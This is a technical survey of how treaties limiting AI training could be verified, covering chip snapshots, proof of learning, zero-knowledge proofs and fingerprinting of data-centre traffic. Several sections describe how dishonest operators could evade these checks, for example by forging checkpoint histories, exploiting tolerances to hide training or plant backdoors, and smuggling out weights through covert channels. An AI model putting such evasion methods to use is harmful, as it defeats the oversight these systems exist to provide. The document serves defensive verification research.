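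Checkpoints disrupt training little because all the chips save their weights together. They would pause training 360 times a day, against 10,000 for random snapshots on a larger cluster. But hashing checkpoints can't replace taking snapshots, because the operator chooses when to save checkpoints and what to put in them. It could save a complete and plausible series from a permitted run while its chips did something else. Checkpoints can still help to explain a snapshot.

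### Has anyone built it?

There seems to be no published prototype of firmware that takes snapshots of weights for a verifier. In April 2026, Ansari cited an assessment that on-chip mechanisms had low readiness and no working prototypes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of logging weights on chips as "Medium" and expects it to take one to five years. It suggests trying the idea on existing chips despite their limited security.

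The nearest thing to a prototype is an experiment by Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*. They point out that the H100 has no built-in sealed logging, and look for measurements that work without trusting the chip's firmware. In one test, the verifier places a large block of random data in the GPU's memory. At a random time within the next two minutes, the verifier sends fresh random numbers, and the GPU must use them to compute a hash that requires many unpredictable reads of the block.

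A correct answer shows that the operator still has the block, and a quick one suggests that the block is still in the GPU's own memory. If the operator has moved it to the host to make room for something else, the GPU has to fetch it over a slower link, so the answer comes late. Monfared and colleagues implemented their methods on two generations of NVIDIA GPUs and could tell from the timing whether the block was in GPU memory or on the host.

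This shows that a verifier can send surprise challenges to a GPU and get useful answers while other work continues. But the challenges test only the verifier's own data, so they don't reveal what is in the rest of the memory, and the paper presents the results as statistical indicators, not proof. The paper's timing rule is also weaker than Shavit's. It picks each waiting time uniformly at random from a fixed range, so an operator knows that a new challenge is least likely just after the last one and certain to arrive by the end of the range.

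### Finding the weights in memory

A chip's memory has no standard place for weights. Different training programs put them in different regions, alongside gradients, batches of data and temporary results. In many large runs, a chip also briefly holds layers fetched from other chips. An interrupt can also come partway through an update, when the memory holds some weights from one step and some from the next.

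Shavit offers two ways to find the weights in memory. The firmware could save a copy of the running program, so that when the operator later said which region held the weights, the verifier could check the claim against the program's source code. Or a trusted server could examine every program before it ran and sign it only if it kept its weights in a known place. Apple's App Store uses a similar method to control what runs on iPhones. Approval in advance makes snapshots simpler and smaller, but researchers change their code constantly, and each change would have to wait for a signature. Checking afterwards avoids the delay but may require the operator to reveal valuable source code.

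*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes that an operator loading a program declare whether the work is training or inference and which memory locations will hold the weights and the data. An honest operator could do this easily, but a dishonest one could declare a region full of weights from a permitted model while training another model elsewhere in memory. To guard against this, the firmware could hash everything and copy a few random blocks from outside the declared region. An inspector who found large amounts of unexplained data there could ask for more evidence.

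Investigators can sometimes find weights without any declaration. In *AI Psychiatry*, Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues (2024) recovered 30 models from copies of main and GPU memory with 100% accuracy and got them running again. The models used standard versions of the TensorFlow and PyTorch frameworks and small research datasets. Nobody was trying to hide them, and none was split over thousands of chips. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, still describe reading AI frameworks' data structures from a memory copy as poorly supported. Recovery would be harder still if an operator wrote its own framework.

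### Telling training from other work

The same chips can train a model, run a finished one or simulate the climate. Shavit sees no straightforward way for firmware to distinguish these uses, and says some chips will have to be exempt from monitoring until one exists. The system could then show only that no forbidden training took place on the chips that the operator allowed the verifier to monitor. Governments might press operators to include more chips over time.

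The firmware could instead take snapshots of everything, to be sorted into training and other work later. A copy of the program would often show whether it was training a model. Running a finished model is one of the easier cases, since the operator can identify the model and the verifier can check its weights. Simulations and other unrelated work are harder because their snapshots would have no training history to be compared with, and their owners may have good reasons to keep the contents private.

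A verifier could use electrical and software readings to decide which snapshots an operator has to explain, even if the readings were too unreliable to prove a violation. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) recorded the current that a GPU drew during inference, several kinds of training and 25 types of non-AI work. In the set-ups tested, a weight update caused a dip in current that could remain visible even with inference before and after it, but an idle or slowed-down chip can also produce a dip. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses ordinary hardware readings to recognise training, and includes tests against operators who try to deceive the detector.

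### Exempting small users

Shavit's scheme requires operators to keep training transcripts even for small runs, because without a transcript the verifier cannot tell whether a shard came from a small run or a large one. A university that uses 16 chips should not have to keep the same records as a company that uses 100,000, yet much of the burden would fall on small operators, whom the rules were never meant to cover.

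Exempting some chips instead would quickly create a loophole, because even a small percentage can hide a very large project. If an operator with 100,000 chips could leave 5% of them unmonitored, 5,000 chips would be exempt. Shavit calculates that about 4,030 H100s running for a year at full theoretical speed could carry out 1.27 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, enough by one well-known rule of thumb to train a model with a trillion weights. Real chips run well below their theoretical speed, so the run would take perhaps two or three years.

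Shavit suggests limiting how exempt chips connect, so that they cannot work together on a large model. This fits the aim better than a percentage, but a verifier would need a way to confirm afterwards how the operator had wired the chips, which the paper does not provide. An operator might also split a run among several providers, each too small to attract attention. Seferis and Fist (2025) argue that regulators could detect this if they could recognise training on each provider's machines, which depends on solving the sorting problem.

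### Reinforcement learning and mixed work

Shavit wrote in 2023, when most of the computing in a large run went into long, steady training on a fixed collection of text. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, some chips generate answers using a recent copy of the weights that they do not update, so a snapshot from one of these chips looks like inference. The verifier can still match the snapshot to the training run if the operator's transcript includes that version of the weights. But the operator could claim that the chip was serving customers, and the snapshot alone would not disprove this.

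*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) classes a period as training if it contains a complete weight update. This definition is sensible for one chip doing one job, but by itself it would leave out the chips that generate and score answers. That omission matters for any rule that counts computing power, because those chips may do a large part of the work. To count them, the verifier would need evidence of where their answers went, and network records could provide some of it.

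Reinforcement learning also weakens one of Shavit's protections against false accounts. An operator training on a fixed collection of text can commit to its data by having the firmware record a hash before the run begins, but it can't do this when the model produces its own training data during the run.

Some forms of fine-tuning leave little trace in the weights. Low-rank adaptation, for example, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. Most of a snapshot would then match the original model, which might be a permitted model that anyone can download. The evidence of new training would be in the additional weights, so firmware that copied only the largest block would miss it.

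Switching chips between training and inference need not reduce the number of training snapshots. A chip that trains for a quarter of each day will record a snapshot of training about once every 40 days instead of every ten. If the operator uses four times as many chips to make up for the lost time, the whole run will still leave about the same number of snapshots. However, the verifier will have to sort through many more snapshots of inference for customers to find them.

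## Checking that a memory record matches the declared training run

A snapshot's hash does not reveal which training run produced the weights, so the verifier has to match it to the operator's training transcript. To make a repeat possible, the transcript must include the random seed and list the data in the order the chips processed it. Shavit connects the snapshot to the transcript as follows:

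1. For each hash that a chip has logged, the operator names the run it came from and hands over hashes of that run's transcript.
2. The verifier picks a snapshot and checks the operator's stored shard against the logged hash.
3. The operator produces the last checkpoint before the snapshot and the data the chips processed in between. A trusted computer repeats those training steps.
4. The result is a full set of weights. One slice of it should match the shard.

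A match is evidence only about the last stretch of training before the snapshot, perhaps half an hour. The operator could still have invented everything earlier, so the verifier also has to check the chain of checkpoints back to the start. Repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original. If the chain passes, the verifier can work out how much computing the run used, search the data for forbidden material, or test the finished model.

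### Proof of learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed repeating only parts of a run. They wanted to settle disputes over stolen models and to check work done by untrusted contractors, but the method suits regulation too. During training, the operator saves the weights every *k* steps, along with the settings, a list of the examples in each batch, and hashes of those examples. The verifier then does the following:

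1. It tests whether the starting weights look like random draws from the declared distribution. If the run started from an existing model, that model needs a proof of its own.
2. It measures how far the weights moved between each checkpoint and the next.
3. In each pass through the data, it picks the *Q* largest moves and repeats the *k* steps behind each one.
4. It accepts the proof if every repeat ends within a small distance of the operator's next checkpoint.

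Jia and colleagues chose to check the largest changes in the weights because normal training moves them gradually, while a forger trying to save computing power would probably need some big jumps.

If a pass through the data takes *S* steps, with a checkpoint every *k* steps, and the verifier repeats *Q* of the segments between checkpoints in each pass, it recomputes a fraction *Qk/S* of the run. With 1,000 steps per pass, a checkpoint every 50 steps and two segments repeated per pass, this is 2 × 50 / 1,000, or 10%. A large language model might instead train for a single pass of 100,000 steps with a checkpoint every 100. Repeating ten of the resulting 1,000 segments recomputes 1% of the run. On a cluster of 100,000 chips, that is as much work as 1,000 chips do over the entire run.

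Repeating ten segments gives little certainty. If the verifier chose them at random, it would have a 65% chance of catching an operator who had faked a tenth of the segments, but only a 10% chance of catching one who had faked one in a hundred. Raising the chance in the second case to 90% would require repeating just over 200 segments, a fifth of the run.

The operator also has to store all 1,000 checkpoints, when it would normally keep about three. For a model with 405 billion weights at two bytes each, the weights alone would take up 810 TB. The total would be several times higher, because repeating the run exactly also requires the optimizer state, which is the set of running values used by the update rule.

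### Why early versions could be forged

Jia and colleagues argued that constructing a plausible history backwards from the finished weights would take at least as much work as training. Other researchers soon found forgeries that took less work and still passed the check. The forged checkpoints only had to pass the verifier's tests, and the rule for choosing which segments to test was public. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) concludes that nobody can yet make the method provably robust.

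The problem is harder under regulation because the operator has the true records and might pay double to hide a forbidden run, whereas Jia and colleagues assumed a thief who lacks the original records and wants to spend less than the cost of training. Shavit therefore sets a stricter standard, called proof of training transcript. The check must accept nearly every true transcript and finish within a fixed amount of computing. It must also reject any transcript with substantially different data or settings, unless the forger spends more than some very large amount. Shavit leaves finding a provably secure method as an open problem.

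Several rules would at least make forgery harder. The verifier could require every run to start from weights that a known random generator produces from a short seed. The operator could not then report one long run as a series of short ones, or claim that a shard was the random starting weights. Logging a hash of the data and settings before training also helps, because the operator cannot yet know what a future snapshot will contain. The verifier could also keep some of its tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity, so that the operator would have to commit to its transcript without knowing which tests it would face.

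### Why an honest repeat gives different weights

Even with the same data, code and random seed, a repeated run can end with slightly different weights. Computers store most non-whole numbers in a format called floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Rounding makes the order of a sum matter. In 32-bit arithmetic:

- (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0
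- 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 = 1

Near 100 million, 32-bit floating-point numbers are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives a result that rounds back to 100,000,000. In the second line, the large numbers cancel first, so the 1 is kept.

A GPU splits each large sum among thousands of cores. Types of GPU differ in the number of cores and the size of their fast memory, so they divide the sums differently. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained the same models on three types of NVIDIA GPU with identical software, seeds and settings meant to force repeatable results. Runs on the same type of GPU matched exactly. Runs on different types drifted further apart as training went on, because each step starts from the slightly different weights left by the last.

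Large clusters add further variation. In Meta's fault-tolerant system, for example, a replica can drop out for a few minutes while the others continue. Repeating such a run would require a transcript that records which replicas contributed to each step.

### How a tolerance leaves room for cheating

Proof of learning allows for these differences by accepting any match within a set tolerance. If the tolerance is too small, the verifier will accuse honest operators whose hardware differs from its own. If it is too large, the operator can make real changes without being detected.

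One of Jia and colleagues' suggestions is to set the tolerance at about the size of an average weight update. An operator could then add roughly one undeclared training step to each segment and still pass. The deviations would not build up, because each repeat starts from the operator's own stored checkpoint. Over the 1,000 segments in the example above, the operator could add about 1,000 undeclared steps.

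An extra 1% matters little if the rule limits total computing power. But if the rule forbids certain data, 1,000 steps on that data might be enough to teach a model something the rule was meant to prevent, or to plant a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers). Shorter segments would allow a tighter tolerance because the repeat would have less time to drift, but the operator would have to store more checkpoints.

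### Recording rounding decisions

Srivastava and colleagues remove the need for a tolerance by having the operator record how it rounded. The operator trains in 64-bit arithmetic and rounds the output of each layer to 32 bits. Rounding usually erases the differences between GPUs, which first appear in the last few digits. It fails when a value lies almost exactly halfway between two 32-bit values. In rounding to whole numbers, for example, one GPU might get 2.4999 and round down to 2, while another gets 2.5001 and rounds up to 3. The operator therefore logs "up" or "down" for values near these halfway points, and the auditor rounds them the same way.

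The two sets of weights then match exactly, so the parties can compare hashes instead of weights. Each party arranges the hashes of its checkpoints in a tree whose top hash depends on all the others. If the top hashes differ, the parties work down the tree to the first checkpoint on which they disagree, which takes about ten exchanges for 1,000 checkpoints. A judge then only has to rerun the training segment that ends at that checkpoint.

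Srivastava and colleagues tested this by training ResNet-50, an image model with 23 million weights, and fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. Every pairing of the three GPU types gave identical results. With their unoptimised prototype, training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the operator and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor.

The main difficulty is the size of the logs. Training GPT-2 produced about 20 MB of logs per step of only 512 tokens (words or parts of words). At that rate, training even this small model on 15 trillion tokens, roughly the scale of a large modern run, would produce nearly 600,000 TB of logs. The auditor needed only 20 to 25 of the logged decisions per step, but nobody can yet predict which ones. An operator might avoid storing most of the logs by recreating the log for a disputed segment later, on the same type of GPU.

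The 64-bit arithmetic is another obstacle, because large runs mostly use 16-bit numbers and an H100's peak speed in 64-bit arithmetic is about a fifteenth of its 16-bit speed. Srivastava and colleagues also leave training across many chips to future work.

The log gives the operator a small opportunity to cheat. An operator that knows which GPU the auditor will use can choose the rounding direction in the few borderline cases and pick the resulting model it prefers. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this could not plant an arbitrary backdoor, since every available model still comes from the declared data and settings, but they have not fully worked out what an operator could achieve this way.

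### Making training exactly repeatable

An operator can instead fix the order of every sum, so that the same type of chip always gives the same answer. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) describes a signed tree of hashes covering the data and training method. Its claim that the operator cannot give a false account depends on training being deterministic in this way.

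In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang measured how much this slows the training of a 7-billion-weight Llama model on eight H100s. Training steps took 1.6% longer with text sequences of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% longer with 4,096 and 8.2% longer with 8,192. Most of the delay came from the backward pass through the model's attention layers, which relate each token to the others.

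This takes far fewer resources than logging rounding decisions, but the test did not cover a common arrangement in which each chip in a server holds a slice of every layer. Those chips must add up their partial results at every layer. In separate tests, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that the fast method for adding them was not repeatable for messages above 128 MB, and that the repeatable methods reduced bandwidth by 64% to 89%. They propose writing a special routine to avoid this loss. The verifier would also need the same type of chip and the same software as the operator, perhaps years after the run.

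Exact repeatability creates a new problem because chips occasionally produce wrong results without warning. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect roughly 100 to 1,000 such errors in a training run for a model with 405 billion weights. If these fell at random across 1,000 segments, between a tenth and almost two thirds of the segments would contain at least one. Some errors might leave the weights unchanged, but an honest operator would probably still fail on some segments. The verifier would therefore have to excuse some failures, and a dishonest operator could try to pass off deliberate changes as hardware errors.

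### Testing whether the declared data left a trace

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, look for signs of the data in the weights. A model tends to fit its most recent training examples unusually well until later training weakens the effect. If a checkpoint shows no such effect for the data the operator says it had just used, the operator probably used something else. The paper combines this test with a way for the operator to commit to the random seed in advance. In the experiments, the paper's checks caught every known attack on proof of learning.

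The test is attractive because it does not depend on reproducing the weights exactly. However, the verifier can apply it only to data it has been given, so it is better at detecting that the operator skipped declared data than that it used undeclared data. Srivastava and colleagues add that the method covers only supervised learning, where each example comes with a correct answer, and that models may not always overfit in this way. It would work best as a first check that takes little compute and helps the verifier choose which segments to repeat.

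### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof cryptographically shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In principle, an operator could use one to prove that certain weights came from certain data by a certain method, while keeping the weights, data and method secret.

Proving that training steps were carried out as declared has taken prohibitively long. Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that needs 22 minutes to prove one step of training a 10-million-weight image model on 16 images. Their own method needed six seconds for the same task, but it requires an auditor whom both sides trust. Of the training proof systems that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe, VeriLoRA handles the largest models, with up to 13 billion weights, and takes about 250 seconds per step. It covers only fine-tuning by low-rank adaptation.

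These systems also work with exact whole-number arithmetic, so the operator first has to convert the model to a form that behaves slightly differently from the one on the GPU. The proof would therefore show a verifier that an approximation of the run was correct, but not the actual run that produced the snapshot.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed a way around both problems in June 2026. Their system checks a random sample of the GPU's actual floating-point operations:

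1. Before training, the operator publishes hashes of the dataset, the starting weights and a private description of the training method.
2. The verifier picks random examples from the dataset. The operator trains on them for one step and proves that it followed the description.
3. During training, the chips hash six sets of intermediate results in every layer at every step. A device on the network hashes the traffic between servers.
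4. Once the record for a period is final, the verifier picks a step and some entries in it. The operator repeats the step on its own chips and proves that those entries are correct and agree with both sets of hashes.

If 4,605 random entries were checked, an operator who had changed at least 1% of a set of results would have about one chance in 10<sup>20</sup> of escaping detection. Catching changes to 0.1% of the entries with the same confidence would require checking ten times as many. Sampling would usually miss a change to a handful of entries, though the change might still show up as a mismatch elsewhere.

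The system seems best suited to limits on computing power. Each proof can include a running total of the arithmetic operations and show that the total is below the limit. An operator who secretly trained on twice the declared data would use undeclared examples in half of its training steps, and seven random checks would catch this 99% of the time.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the operator's costs would rise by 2% to 10%, mostly from making training repeatable. For a $100 million run of 100,000 steps, they estimate that a realistic set of challenges would cost $326,000, including ten proofs of a complete step. Each of those proofs would take seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost about $14,000. Proving every step would cost $1.4 billion, 14 times as much as the training, so the system depends entirely on sampling.

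Apart from the overhead of making training repeatable, these figures are mostly estimates for a system that nobody has built. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems. The riskiest is that nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of a whole language model's backward pass in the GPU's own arithmetic. Their first target is a model with one million weights. Failure to solve this problem would force a redesign, so the paper's title is stronger than the evidence supports. The basic design also excludes reinforcement learning, runs spread over several data centres, and models that send each token through only some of their weights, as many recent large models do.

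This kind of proof shows that the declared run was genuine, but not that the operator's other chips were idle or doing something permitted. The verifier would still need snapshots or other records from those chips.

### How the demonstrations compare with a frontier run

The table compares each method with Meta's Llama 3.1 run of 2024 (405 billion weights on 16,384 GPUs). Meta's newer system is larger, so the gaps are now wider.

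| Method | Largest published test found | Overhead | Distance from the Llama 3.1 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding logs (Srivastava and colleagues) | Fine-tuning a model with 117 million weights | Operator 20–40% slower, auditor 30–70% | About 3,500 times fewer weights; no training across many chips |
| Exactly repeatable training (Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues) | Timed steps of a 7-billion-weight model on 8 GPUs | 1.6–8.2% | 58 times fewer weights, 2,048 times fewer GPUs |
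| Zero-knowledge proof of low-rank fine-tuning | Single steps on a 13-billion-weight model | About 250 seconds per step | 31 times fewer weights, most of them fixed |
| Zero-knowledge proof of full training | Image models with tens of millions of weights | 22 minutes per step for 10 million weights | Thousands of times fewer weights; approximate arithmetic |
| Zero-knowledge proof tied to network traffic | None | 2–10%, estimated | Not built |

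Exactly repeatable training is the closest to practical use. The remaining engineering work is clear, and operators might accept the measured overhead. It would also let the verifier replace the tolerance in proof of learning with an exact comparison, leaving much less room for forgery. The verifier would still have to repeat parts of the run somewhere, using the operator's most valuable secrets as input.

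### Who recomputes, and what the verifier sees

In Jia and colleagues' version, the verifier repeats segments of the training on its own machines and sees the weights. If the dataset is private, the operator can wait until the segments are chosen and reveal only the examples needed for them. But the share of the dataset revealed grows with each pass through the data. If the verifier repeats 10% of every pass, ten passes reveal about 65% of the dataset. An operator might accept this with a court as the verifier, but not with a rival government.

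Srivastava and colleagues propose an auditor who retrains the whole model, and who therefore needs access to everything used in the training and must own enough chips to repeat it. They suggest that two competing training companies could audit each other. With several auditors, one honest auditor is enough to catch a false result. The arrangement makes sense for a customer who has paid for a small fine-tuning job, but hardly for a laboratory's most advanced model.

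Shavit proposes a neutral cluster that both the verifier and the operator trust, with no outside connection and no permanent storage. The verifier brings the hashes and the operator brings the weights, data and settings. The cluster checks that these match the hashes, reruns the chosen training segments, compares the result with the snapshot, and reports only a pass or a fail. It can then run tests on the data or the finished model. Both sides would have to approve these tests, since a verifier who could run any program might extract secrets through the answers.

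Such a cluster would be large. If Meta's 100,000 GPUs form 15 replicas, each replica has about 6,700. A neutral cluster the size of one replica would have to do the work of all 15 one after another, so a 20-second step would take about five minutes and a 100-step segment more than eight hours. Ten segments would take three and a half days. A smaller cluster would take longer, and Shavit notes that each type of AI chip might need its own cluster. Each side would also have to be confident that the other had not tampered with any of the thousands of chips.

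Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues avoid the neutral cluster by having the operator repeat the steps on its own machines. The verifier receives only hashes and a proof, but it could infer the number of layers and the model's approximate size from them. In the stronger version of their design, however, the verifier owns the device that hashes the network traffic. In many large runs that traffic includes the weights, because servers fetch layers from one another during every step. The operator would therefore have to be sure that the device releases only hashes.

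## Records from outside the chip's memory: counters, power and network traffic

Memory snapshots and repeated training runs both risk exposing the operator's weights to the verifier. A verifier could instead record activity outside the computation itself, such as how many chip-hours a customer rented, how much electricity a site used, or what data crossed its network. Operators already collect much of this for their own purposes. These records are cheaper to collect and expose fewer secrets, but most of them reveal less about training.

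| Record | Where it comes from | What it can show | What it leaves open | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing records | A cloud provider's accounts | The most computing a customer could have done | What the customer computed; chips elsewhere | Untested against false reports |
| Operation counters | The chip | How much arithmetic the chip did | Which model the arithmetic was for | Untested as evidence |
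| Power metering | Usually the whole site | Whether a large cluster is busy | Whether the work is training | None published for detecting training |
| Workload classifiers | Server and network readings | Whether a job looks like AI training | Jobs disguised on purpose | 5%, with cooperative users |
| Traffic fingerprints | Links into and out of a site | Whether declared work explains what left | Work whose results stay inside | No hardware built |
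| Location checks | Signal delay between a chip and known servers | Roughly where the chip is | What the chip computes | Early prototype only |

### Billing records and operation counters

Cloud providers log the type of chip each customer uses, the hours of use, how the chips are connected, and their power and network use. Providers need these records for billing and fraud detection, so Ansari rates them as usable now.

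Chip-hours put an upper limit on how many operations a customer can have run. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. At full theoretical speed in 16-bit arithmetic, an H100 would need about 2.8 million hours to perform that many, or half as long in 8-bit arithmetic. A customer who rented one million H100-hours therefore can't have exceeded that threshold on those chips. Ten million H100-hours, however, could have been used either to train a very large model or to run a popular chatbot.

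Ansari describes a proposal under which providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and send a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. A customer could avoid the warning by splitting the work among several providers. The method also doesn't cover a company that trains in its own data centre, since nobody bills it for chip time.

Operation counters would cover such a company, because they are on the chip. But chipmakers designed them for debugging and made them accessible through firmware, so Ansari considers them the weakest form of on-chip metering against a dishonest operator. Even a counter that nobody could reset would give only a total, which wouldn't distinguish training from inference, or one large run from ten small ones.

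Ansari suggests using the existing counters for domestic regulation, where providers cooperate. Between rivals, Ansari suggests a stronger mechanism, a separate "guarantee processor" sealed in an enclosure with the AI chip, which would monitor every instruction and all data going in and out. It could keep a count that the operator can't reset. But all of the chip's traffic would have to pass through it, and nobody has published how much this would slow the chip down.

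### Power meters and workload classifiers

Data centres already meter their electricity, and a long training run draws a lot of it steadily. Ansari gives the example of BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, whose training used about 3,600 kWh a day, an average of 150 kW. A site with 100,000 H100s running at their rated 700 watts each draws 70 MW, before counting cooling and the rest of the servers. A run the size of BLOOM's would add about 0.2% to that load, which would probably not be noticeable in readings from a meter at the site's entrance.

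Site meters are better at showing that a big cluster exists and is busy. Infrared images can also reveal an undeclared data centre by its heat, whereas all the other records cover only sites that the verifier already knows about. But climate simulations, molecular modelling and financial modelling can draw power much as training does. Ansari found no published false-positive rate for detecting training from power use, and argues that regulators need one before they base decisions on such detection. Sensors on individual GPUs pick up much more detail, including the dips in current during weight updates, but a verifier would have to install and protect a very large number of them.

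Workload classifiers are machine-learning programs that recognise types of job from power use, network traffic, memory bandwidth and how busy the chips' cores are. According to Ansari, classifiers trained on records from an MIT computing cluster identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures.

Even at this accuracy, most of the flagged jobs can be false alarms if AI training is rare. Suppose a provider runs 1,000 jobs, of which ten are AI training, and the classifier is wrong 5% of the time on both kinds. It would find nine or ten of the training jobs, but it would also flag about 50 others. A regulator could use the list to decide whom to ask for more evidence, but the list would not be enough to justify a fine.

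The users in these tests also weren't trying to hide anything. Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested the method on workloads disguised as non-AI work, and that accuracy falls when a customer spreads training over several providers. The share of a chip's instructions that multiply and add numbers may also help distinguish AI from other software, but it would help less in telling training from inference, because both consist largely of such operations.

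### Fingerprinting the traffic into and out of a data centre

A secretly trained model is of limited use to its owner if neither the weights nor the model's answers can leave the building. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose recording everything that crosses a data centre's boundary, so that the operator has to account for it later. Their gateway device works as follows:

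1. Equipment at the entrance decrypts incoming traffic and passes it to the gateway. Outgoing traffic takes the same route in reverse.
2. The gateway overwrites any part of a packet's header that a sender could choose freely, such as the port number, with a random value.
3. It holds packets for a few milliseconds and releases them on a fixed schedule.
4. A processor hashes the contents of the packets in groups and sends the hashes to the verifier.
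5. The operator stores the full contents. Later the verifier picks some of the hashes, and the operator has to supply the matching data to an isolated facility, which repeats the declared computation and checks that it produces the same traffic.

Steps 2 and 3 are there because a sender can hide a message in details that look meaningless. For example, a customer can send one hidden bit per request by choosing between two port numbers. At 1,000 requests a second, that is about 10 MB a day. A sender can also hide a message in the gaps between packets.

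The gateway handles the operator's private data and produces the verifier's evidence, so neither side would accept a device that only the other controls. A processor that both sides trust would solve this, but it may be impossible to build. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey of ways to verify chip manufacturing, which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable state. Such a state could alter a chip's material during production without changing its visible layout.

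Their design avoids the problem by letting each side watch the other's devices. The verifier relies on its own hash processor. A passive splitter, which can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together, gives the operator a copy of everything this processor sends. The operator computes the same hashes, so it would notice any extra data. Before the hashes leave the site, they pass through an operator-controlled device that removes any message hidden in their timing. A second splitter lets the verifier check that this device hasn't changed the hashes.

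The two sides generate the random values in step 2 together. Each commits to a number before either reveals theirs, and the device then combines the two numbers, so neither side can choose the result. Both sides still have to inspect the splitters, but these contain no electronics in which to hide anything.

Hashes can reveal private data if each one covers too little. A language model produces text in tokens from a vocabulary of perhaps 200,000. If every hash covered a single token in a predictable format, the verifier could hash the whole vocabulary and match each hash to its token. Cankaya and colleagues would prevent this by putting at least ten tokens in each message, or by hashing about 100 packets together.

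### How close the gateway is to working

Nobody has built the gateway in hardware. Cankaya and colleagues simulated it in Python, and the simulation handled about 39 megabits (roughly 5 megabytes) a second. They estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs serving customers at full capacity would send out about 40 gigabytes a second, roughly 8,000 times as much.

Specialised hardware could probably close most of this gap. Other researchers have built devices that clean up packet headers at 100 gigabits a second, and stock exchanges already record their traffic with similar equipment. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a reprogrammable chip costing about $4,000 could hash 410 gigabits a second using 13% of its circuits. These figures come from separate components, so they don't show that the combined device would work. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to take a small team of engineers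 a few months.

Storage would be affordable even with very wasteful record-keeping. The operator would store up to 1,260 petabytes a year, on hard drives costing about €22.5 million. The verifier's hashes would take up another 200 petabytes, though hashing packets in larger groups would greatly reduce this.

The largest remaining leak is in the model's answers. If the isolated facility can't repeat a computation exactly, it has to accept small differences, and an operator can hide data in them. The paper estimates this leak at about 0.1 bits per token. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs at full capacity could then leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exactly repeatable inference would close the leak, and Cankaya and colleagues think it is achievable if operators log details such as software versions and how they grouped requests. An operator could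 also send messages by faking hardware failures, but only at about a kilobit a day.

The paper's estimates are for a site that answers customers' requests. At a training site, gradients and weights travel between chips inside the building and never reach the gateway, so the verifier would have hashes of the training data going in and perhaps of a finished model coming out, with little in between. An operator could train a forbidden model, use it only inside the site, for instance to do research, and then send out a few short conclusions. Cankaya and colleagues accept that the gateway alone can't rule this out. They suggest adding taps (devices that copy network traffic) inside the cluster and checking that the declared work accounts for the chips' time.

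### MIRI's design for rival states

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, has published a plan for a complete system of this kind, Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. The plan combines the gateway with an audit facility inside the operator's data centre, so confidential data never leaves the site, even in encrypted form. The system should fit existing AI hardware, take weeks or months to install, and cost less than 10% (ideally less than 1%) as much as the hardware it monitors.

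The audit facility would contain at least three small clusters from different supply chains. The operator trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. All the clusters receive the same data and repeat the same computation, and no result leaves the facility unless their results match.

A trusted computer has to be simple enough to check, which makes it too slow to run a large model. Each party would therefore pair a trusted computer with ordinary AI chips that it doesn't trust. The trusted computer gives the chips the inputs but not the operator's declared answer, so a compromised chip has to do the calculation and can't just return the expected answer.

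Cankaya says an operator fails the audit if it can't produce data that matches a hash. If the repeated computation gives a different answer, the parties investigate whether the operator lied or something broke. They also investigate if the three clusters disagree. A dishonest device could make a deliberate error to leak one bit of information, so the parties would agree in advance on how many errors to tolerate.

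Cankaya doesn't think it is enough to check totals, such as the number of operations in a training run or the share of chips used for training. The draft's example rules include registering every model before use and banning certain uses, and checking compliance with these requires evidence about individual computations. A treaty that only capped computing power could be verified with much less evidence and intrusion, so negotiators would need to settle the rules before choosing a system.

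Training is again harder to monitor than inference. For inference, a monitored boundary can enclose just a few hundred chips. The traffic crossing it would include file transfers and job management as well as the model's text, and Cankaya treats the actual mix as an open question. For training, either the boundary has to enclose the whole cluster or taps have to record the much faster links that carry gradients and checkpoints. Cankaya expects that such taps could record only random samples. Engineers at Amodo Design are still testing whether passive splitters work at these speeds under realistic conditions. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' proposal to hash traffic between servers may face the same difficulty.

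As an optional check, the verifier could use timed memory challenges like those Monfared and colleagues tested. These challenges would fill all the memory of a group of chips, to show that it had no room for anything else. The check would take tens of minutes for the memory and hours for the disks. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that network timing can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

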